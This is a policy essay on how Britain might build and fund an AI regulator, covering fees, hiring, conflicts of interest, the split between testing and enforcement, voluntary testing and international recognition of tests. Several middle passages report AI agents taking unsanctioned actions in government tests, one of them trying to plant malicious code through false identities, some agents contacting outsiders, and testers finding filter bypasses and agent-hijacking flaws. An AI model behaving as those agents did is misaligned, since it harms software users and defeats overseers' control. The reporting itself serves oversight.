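Nuclear regulators charge the companies they regulate. By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover almost all of its budget this way, apart from some excluded activities. In 2024 this came to roughly 85 per cent of its total budget. It charges applicants by the hour for work on their cases and each operating power reactor more than $5 million a year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers nearly all its costs from the British nuclear industry.

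At the Commission's standard 2025 rate of $318 an hour, an AI evaluation of 48 person-weeks would cost about $611,000 (48 × 40 × 318). This is plausible, though slightly above the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic outside audit.

Under hourly charging, a developer with a simple, well-documented model pays less, and one that submits a confused safety case pays for the extra work. But applicants can't control how efficiently officials work, and a startup may avoid talking to the regulator early because every meeting costs money. Congress accepted this criticism in 2024 and cut the rate for applicants with advanced nuclear reactor designs, who paid $148 an hour from October 2025.

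An AI law could fund the regulator's basic costs from the levy and allow hourly charges only for unusual work, such as a second evaluation after a developer fails the first. The regulator should never charge for early conversations or incident reports, since it wants more of both.

The political protection comes from the details of the levy. A clause might read:

The legislature sets the regulator's budget for three years at a time. Each covered developer pays a share of it in proportion to its worldwide turnover. The tax authority collects the levy and pays it to the regulator in full. No minister may reduce or delay the payment.

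The regulator should also hold a reserve of about six months' spending, so that a developer can't leave it short of money by disputing the bill. Because developers will object that guaranteed income gives the regulator little reason to economise, a public auditor should examine its spending each year. If the auditor finds waste, the legislature can cut the budget at the next three-year review.

### Pay and hiring

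Transformer reported that the AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap slightly. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities.

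AISI avoided much of this. It could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, even though the AI Office had a law to enforce and AISI did not. The comparison suggests that ordinary civil service rules were a large part of the EU's problem.

A statute can let the regulator set its own pay, as US bank regulators have been able to do since 1989. Paying 20 evaluators an extra £100,000 each would cost £2 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of AISI's budget. That would not match the companies' best offers, but it doesn't have to, because some people will accept less money for interesting work in the public interest if the gap is not too large.

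The law should also let the regulator:

- hire directly, with a target of six weeks from application to offer;
- employ foreign nationals who pass security checks;
- offer fixed terms of two to four years to people who don't want a whole career in government;
- choose evaluators by a practical test instead of formal qualifications.

Other civil servants may reasonably resent a small group that earns far more than they do, so the higher rates should apply only to jobs that the regulator can show it has failed to fill at normal rates.

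### Secure computing

A regulator needs some computing power of its own, because if it tests only through developers' systems, it can't easily check open-weight models, repeat an old test or keep its test questions secret.

A trillion-parameter model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes fits on one server with eight 141-gigabyte chips, leaving little memory for long tasks. But an evaluation may need dozens of copies running for days. Renting 500 chips all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $8.8 million.

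Several of the largest cloud companies develop frontier models or own shares in companies that do. If the regulator rents computing power from one of them, that company might learn which rivals' models the regulator is testing and when. The regulator should own its most sensitive equipment, or at least encrypt its work and divide it between suppliers. It also needs enough trained staff to keep a dangerous model contained, and the staffing estimate includes six people for this. Without them, the regulator should do its most dangerous tests elsewhere.

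### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a developer, and many will want to do so again. Banning them all from working for the regulator would deprive it of expertise it needs, so the law has to address the specific ways a past or future employer could influence a decision.

The EU's rules for the AI Office's scientific panel are a useful starting point. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from being employees of an AI provider during their two-year term, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission appointed 60 experts, the maximum, in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert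 support*, 2026).

These rules don't expressly forbid experts from owning a developer's shares, and they set no waiting period before or after an expert's term. Experts are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the Regulation doesn't provide pay for alerts about dangerous models that they prepare on their own initiative. Those alerts are the work most likely to embarrass the Office, and a new law should provide pay for them.

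Declaring an interest may not be enough for a regulator's leaders. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research. Clifford was taking a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest, and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person sit out some decisions. The statute should answer that question for a regulator's board, because a chair who has to withdraw whenever a major developer is discussed can't do the job.

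#### Jobs in industry

Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to join. In a 2016 study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The study did not test whether those reviewers had been lenient, and a reviewer might just as well impress a future employer by being rigorous. But when so many reviewers move to the industry, it is hard for the public to tell whether they were lenient.

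US banking law has a narrow rule that would suit AI. A senior examiner who has spent at least two of the past 12 months in charge of examining a bank can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving. The examiner can still work for most other banks. An AI law could combine a similar rule with a ban on shares:

> No official of the regulator may own shares in a covered developer or hold any other right whose value depends on its success. For 12 months after leaving, an official may not work for a developer whose model they evaluated or investigated in their last two years at the regulator. For 24 months, they may not lobby the regulator on behalf of any developer.

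New recruits from industry may own private-company shares that they can't sell quickly. The regulator could give them a year to sell and, until they do, keep them off all frontier cases involving that company or its close rivals. US law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest, which makes the requirement to sell less likely to deter recruits.

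A longer ban on working for AI companies after leaving the regulator would better protect its independence but make hiring even harder. Two years without work at any AI company is a lot to ask of a 28-year-old on a public salary. If the regulator bars former staff from working in their field, it should keep paying them for at least part of that period.

### Whether the testing body should also enforce the law

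Britain has to decide whether to give legal powers to AISI or to another body. The Tony Blair Institute, in a paper that drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, proposes making AISI an independent statutory body but not a regulator. It argues that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical adviser and its productive relationship with companies. It suggests modelling AISI on the National Data Guardian, which gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

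The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also keeps the roles separate. It stresses that AISI is not a regulator, wants to protect and strengthen its work, and leaves decisions about acceptable risk to the government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a regulator that would cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). That regulator might have little time for frontier testing unless the law reserved part of its budget for it.

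ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to turn AISI into a licensing regulator under the science department. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need one too. A board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

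Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would also need a licence. A leading AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵, so about 100 of them would reach the threshold. AISI might then spend much of its time on paperwork for companies that have never trained a frontier model. The proposal could keep the combined regulator and drop most of these licences.

#### The case for separation

The argument about trust is weaker than it was in 2024, when AISI depended entirely on voluntary access and had to avoid frightening companies. If a law gave AISI a right of access, developers would have to provide their models whether or not they trusted it, though trust would still affect how freely their engineers talked.

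A better reason to separate testing from enforcement is to protect the evidence. If the same managers run a test and then fine a company because of it, they will be reluctant to admit that the test was flawed. Testers who know that a bad score will automatically stop a release may also hesitate to report a doubtful result. American aviation has long separated similar jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration's work, but has no power to ground aircraft.

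Separation has drawbacks, though. Both bodies need people who understand frontier models, and few people do. Handing over a case also takes time. If the enforcer spent ten days repeating AISI's analysis, most of a 14-day waiting period would be gone. An enforcer can also ignore advice. The Transportation Secretary, for example, must formally answer the safety board's recommendations within 90 days but doesn't have to accept them.

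A well-funded tester would be of limited use if the body that received its findings could not afford the lawyers to act on them. By 2024 the British government had allocated £400 million to the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until the end of the decade and £10 million to improve existing regulators' ability to deal with AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

#### What to choose

Britain should separate testing from enforcement, because it already has a strong testing body in AISI and would need to add only a modest enforcement body. On the staffing estimate above, the enforcement body would need about 34 people for incidents, law, investigation, standards and management, with perhaps five technical staff who could question AISI's conclusions. A country that starts with ten experts should put them all in one regulator, but have different managers sign the test report and the enforcement decision.

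Both bodies need to be independent of the department that promotes the AI industry. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced measures to expand British AI firms and to protect the country from AI threats in the same package. A government can reasonably want both, but the same officials should not have to choose between them in a particular case. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission.

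The statute also has to guarantee independence from the start. The Tony Blair Institute points out that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, which made it less effective. The heads of both bodies should serve fixed terms of five or six years, and ministers should be able to remove them only for serious misconduct or incapacity.

The law then has to connect the two bodies closely enough for a finding to lead to a decision:

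The testing body must send the enforcement body every evaluation report, with the underlying data, on the day the report is complete. The enforcement body must decide within five working days whether to act, or within 72 hours if the report describes an imminent danger. If it rejects the testing body's conclusion, it must give written reasons, and the testing body may publish its response.

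## Combining the law with voluntary testing and with other countries' rules

AISI built its testing without a statute, and it still relies on developers' goodwill for much of what it learns. A law could secure its access but might reduce that goodwill. Most frontier developers are foreign, so a British law has to work alongside American and EU rules that Parliament doesn't control.

### What voluntary testing has delivered

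At the November 2023 international summit, nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to the UK government. The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Foxxelabs' *Government Pre-Release AI Model Testing* reports that the institute's successor, CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

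In July 2026, the UK's AI minister told Parliament that three developers were giving AISI early access to their recent core models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

| Developer | AISI's access before release | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recent core models | Since August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Recent core models, but not Mythos 5.1 | Since August 2024 |
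| Google DeepMind | Recent core models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Yes |
| Microsoft and xAI | Not among the developers the minister named | Yes |

Because this access is voluntary, no rule guarantees the testers a minimum number of days or a particular version of the model. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and warned that their time and resources had been limited. The terms improved in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers use versions of their systems with some safeguards removed.

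With that deeper access, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for manipulating the agent could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Government testers also found a general method of getting past the filters on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response.

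Repairs like these improve the product at little cost, so developers have good commercial reasons to make them. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a bad result threatened the release.

Testing also gives ministers evidence that doesn't come from the companies. Over four days in July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of AI agents and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created false online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it.

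AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the rate of about 8 per cent (10 of 122) doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Some of the agents contacted people outside the test, so there is a real risk of agents escaping from a government test.

### Where voluntary testing stops

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) described the main weaknesses of the British arrangement six months after it began. Three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it requested. When developers did cooperate, testers could usually only prompt the model, and could not examine its training data. The institute also warned that a developer could let AISI test one version and build its products on another. AISI had no power to block a release or attach conditions to it.

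Some of this criticism is out of date because access is now wider and deeper. The institute also went too far in arguing that testing is only meaningful if a regulator can refuse approval, as the repairs of 2025 show. But it was right about the lack of power, which hasn't changed. AISI says its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The public may therefore never learn that a developer ignored a finding.

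The minister's evidence in July leaves similar gaps. "Core" models need not include specialised models or models a company uses only internally. Anthropic was on the minister's list but released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. The government has not ruled out a law. In a letter to the House of Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

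The American arrangement is harder to judge. The government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). If the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept to them.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. If no statute protects the testers, an informal request can change whom they answer to.

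### Whether compulsion would end candid cooperation

British officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator, according to Guardian reporting cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). That access is valuable, since AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

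Developers might also stop sharing anything the law didn't require. An engineer who now tells AISI that a safeguard seems fragile might instead send the required documents and leave further questions to a lawyer.

Nuclear power is a good test of this objection. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, review each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The companies' chief executives learn how they compare with their peers, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the same plants and can fine them or shut them down.

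In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission did not have to give a campaign group reports that INPO had voluntarily shared with the Commission, partly because companies would be less willing to share such material if the government then published it.

So strict regulation can coexist with candid cooperation, but INPO's separation from the regulator and its promise of secrecy both help. Even together, INPO's reviews and the Commission's inspections can miss serious damage. They failed to catch a problem in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

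AI developers may also have less reason to be open with each other than nuclear companies, which rarely compete for the same customers and all suffer if one of them has an accident. An AI law should therefore not depend on developers' openness for anything essential. It would create a legal right of access to models offered in Britain, and only research beyond that would need the developer's goodwill.

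### Four ways to join the two

#### A legal minimum with voluntary research above it

The law could require a core set of evaluations and leave developers free to do extra research with AISI. For example, a developer might let AISI study an experimental monitoring system that it has not yet decided to use. To encourage this, the statute could promise some confidentiality:

> The testing body does not have to tell the enforcement body what it learns in a voluntary research project, unless it finds evidence of a serious danger, a reportable incident or deliberate deception. A voluntary project does not delay or replace a mandatory evaluation.

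The main risk is that developers treat the minimum as all they need to do. They might also label an embarrassing test "research" to keep it from the enforcer. The regulator should decide which tests are mandatory, and the exceptions in the clause should apply whatever the developer calls the project.

#### A code that helps developers prove compliance

Under a presumption of compliance, a developer that follows an approved code or standard counts as obeying the law unless the regulator proves otherwise. This gives developers clear instructions and saves the regulator from examining every choice they make.

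The EU Code of Practice has a weaker effect, since only a harmonised standard will create a full presumption of conformity. But the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the Code by August 2025, when the duties began. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the major Chinese developers were on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

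Officials may start checking whether a company has signed the voluntary code instead of what the company does. Companies can also pressure the drafters to weaken the code by threatening not to sign. The regulator should be able to overturn the presumption that a signatory complies with the law with a single convincing test result, and a developer that chooses another way to comply should face the same standard of proof as other developers.

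#### Credit for outside tests already done

A law could also accept results from tests that a developer has already paid for. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US do something similar for medical devices, where one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve all five.

There may soon be more outside work on frontier models to accept. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In October, Anthropic let six METR researchers see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. METR doesn't need permission to publish its findings, but Anthropic can make it omit some information,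 including details of the model's architecture (Lin (2026), *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

However, a developer might submit only the tests that went well. Suppose a developer hires five evaluators who work independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular danger. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, so the developer will probably be able to submit a report that doesn't mention the danger.

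To prevent this, a developer that wants credit should have to list every outside evaluation it commissioned, including any it ended early. The regulator should receive the unredacted results and check that the evaluator tested the same version of the model. It could then, for example, accept the results of the hacking tests and repeat only the biological ones. It should still make its own judgment of the model as a whole.

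#### Liability protection in return for testing

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. This defence could lead developers to accept outside tests they would otherwise avoid, and might win their support for a law.

In American medical law, whether federal approval of a product blocks state-law claims over its safety can depend on the wording of the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man's heart catheter had burst during an operation, and the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full approval of the device blocked the state-law claims that it was unsafe. The statute on devices expressly barred conflicting state requirements. The statute on drugs did not, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the court let a musician keep the damages she had won after she lost an arm because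 of an injected anti-nausea drug, even though the FDA had approved the drug and its label.

Immunity from liability would serve the public poorly because tests for frontier models are unreliable. If an evaluation missed a danger, victims could not recover their losses from the developer, and the developer would have less reason to keep looking for the danger after release. A better law would let a court treat thorough testing as evidence of reasonable care, and might protect a developer from punitive damages for a risk it had properly tested for. The developer should lose both benefits if it misled the evaluator or made a material change to the model without a new test.

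### Whether a British law would drive developers away

In early December 2026, two senior figures in Britain gave very different views on testing. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Lin reports that she was especially concerned about open-weight models and called their release "a one-way door". According to Business Quarter, she wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

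The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that a legal step would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

The two positions are not complete opposites, because Metreweli appealed to developers and did not propose a British statute. But aircraft makers and drug companies submit to safety assessment because they can't sell their products otherwise, so the comparison with them supports a stronger measure than a request.

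Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is wrong if it refers to a law on models sold in that country. Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether developers would accept those terms or leave is a more serious question.

#### What happened in the EU

The best evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found 68 delays or non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common regulatory cause, particularly its rules on training models with personal data.

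These results support part of Reynolds's argument, since regulation has sometimes kept models out of Europe. But GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but software developers in the EU could use the model from the start.

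Meta accounted for a large share of the problem, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. A policy based on the average could therefore give too much weight to Meta's choices.

The data end before August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. As far as is publicly known, it has since used them only to ask for information. The Act also has no release gate, so the EU's experience can't show how developers would react to one. It does show that a law with evaluation duties and large fines didn't drive the main developers out of a big market before enforcement began.

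Britain has a much smaller market, so a developer's threat to leave it is more credible, but the country still produces about 3 per cent of the world's economic output. If a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion made the same share of its sales in Britain, it would earn about $1.2 billion a year there. Avoiding a $600,000 evaluation is not a good reason to give up that revenue, though fear of delay, lawsuits or stricter rules elsewhere might be.

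Developers would more likely stay but launch later in Britain. With a 14-day waiting period, a company could release a model elsewhere on the first day and in Britain two weeks later. To show why speed matters, Smith cites researchers who used OpenAI tools in October to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70 per cent of websites. British companies would want such tools as early as attackers had them, which is another reason to allow limited use during a delay.

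Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law. According to GovAI, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

#### Reaching foreign developers

A British law could apply whenever a developer offers a model to people or businesses in the UK, directly or through a cloud company. It could also require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in Britain, as the EU Act does for most general-purpose models from outside the EU. The regulator would then have a British company or person that could receive its orders and answer in court.

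This approach can't cover a model that a developer uses only in California. The officials' worry about AISI is strongest in this case, because AISI would still need voluntary cooperation to study the model, and the developer might refuse in retaliation for a strict law.

Parliament could reduce the risk by bringing the law into force in stages. Duties to notify the regulator, report incidents and provide access could begin after six months. The power to delay a release could start later, on a fixed date so that ministers could not postpone it indefinitely. In the meantime, Britain could negotiate agreements with other countries to accept each other's tests.

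### Recognising other countries' tests

Testing the same model separately in every country would waste the time of scarce evaluators. If a full evaluation takes 48 person-weeks, three countries that each run their own will need 144 person-weeks in total. If one country leads and the other two each spend 12 person-weeks checking its work, the total falls to 72.

Aircraft regulators already divide their work in this way. Under an agreement between the US and the EU that took effect in 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home market certifies a new aircraft. The other authority then validates the result without repeating the whole certification, concentrating on new or unusual features and on points where its own rules differ.

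The Boeing 737 MAX showed the risk of relying on another country's safety checks. European regulators approved the aircraft in 2017, relying partly on American work that missed the danger of MCAS, its flight-control software. After the crashes, they insisted on their own review of the redesigned aircraft. The US let it fly again in November 2020, but the EU waited until January 2021.

An agreement on AI should therefore let each country rely on another's tests without obliging it to accept the conclusion. It would need several conditions:

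- Both regulators test for the same harms and identify the exact version of the model.
- The evaluators meet the same rules on competence and independence.
- The lead regulator shares the full report and the underlying data.
- Each country can run extra tests and can restrict a model in an emergency.
- Either side can suspend the agreement if the other's testing body loses its independence.

The British and American institutes' joint tests in 2024 are a good start, because they required the two teams to compare methods on the same model. But CAISI, the American institute, would be an awkward partner for a formal agreement while it has no testing statute of its own and its staff may answer informally to the White House. The EU's AI Office has clearer legal powers, so an agreement with it would be easier to write. Developers that already prepare an evaluation for the EU could then enter the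 British market with little extra work.

Cooperation with China would probably have to start with less sensitive matters. Metreweli suggested that Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation. Shared methods for testing open-weight models would be a practical first step, because anyone can download those models and check the results without access to a company's secrets.

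### State and federal law in the United States

The US has a similar problem within its own borders. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and developers would prefer not to comply with a different law in every state. Congress can override state laws, either by creating a federal duty that conflicts with them or by expressly barring states from regulating a subject.

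The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, AI Central notes. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

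After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring evaluation before release, but its August framework and the September accord were both voluntary. A moratorium or a successful court case could therefore remove the legal duties that states impose on developers, leaving only the promises developers have made at the federal level.

There is a reasonable case for a single national law. The risks cross state borders, federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed for some weapons tests, and one good evaluation is better than several hurried ones. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws, but it would at least add new measures, including licensed evaluators and emergency powers that no state has.

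A second regulator can notice what the first one misses. California's air regulator helped expose Volkswagen's cheating when it tested the company's updated cars. State laws are also easier to pass and amend than federal ones, so states can try out rules before Congress adopts them.

SB 53 contains a small example of a compromise. It lets California's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A federal statute could apply the same idea more widely:

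> This Act replaces a state duty only when a federal duty of the same kind is in force and a federal body has the money and staff to enforce it. If that body takes no action within 90 days of a complaint, a state may enforce the federal duty in court.

Under this clause, developers would follow one set of rules unless Congress severely underfunded the federal regulator, in which case state rules would still apply to them.

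### The four principles for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, proposed four principles to start the discussion, in evidence to MPs that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcribes:

1. **Control at every level.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
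2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
3. **Independent verification.** Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. **AI for good.** Developers try to keep powerful models in the hands of people who will use them well, while society gets the greatest benefit.

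AISI had warned Burnham in a letter the day before that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also told the MPs that some people in the leading companies had said intervention was needed. This makes it less likely that those companies would leave Britain over a moderate testing law, although they may well prefer one set of international rules.

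The second and third principles come closest to a testing law. They leave open who appoints the experts, which models the experts can examine and what happens when they find a danger. A developer could satisfy the third by inviting an evaluator in for a week and ignoring the report. The fourth is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because the developer can't choose who downloads them.

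The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate because the US, China and the EU all belong to it, but it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. According to Business Quarter, the government wants an agreement called the Manchester Compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and intends to remain free to introduce protections while the talks continue.

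Bank regulators have made a similar arrangement work. The Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors has no power to make law, but since its first agreement in 1988, many countries have written its minimum capital standards for banks into their own rules. A Manchester Compact could likewise set common AI tests and reporting formats, which each country would then enforce. Britain would need its own statute to enforce them.
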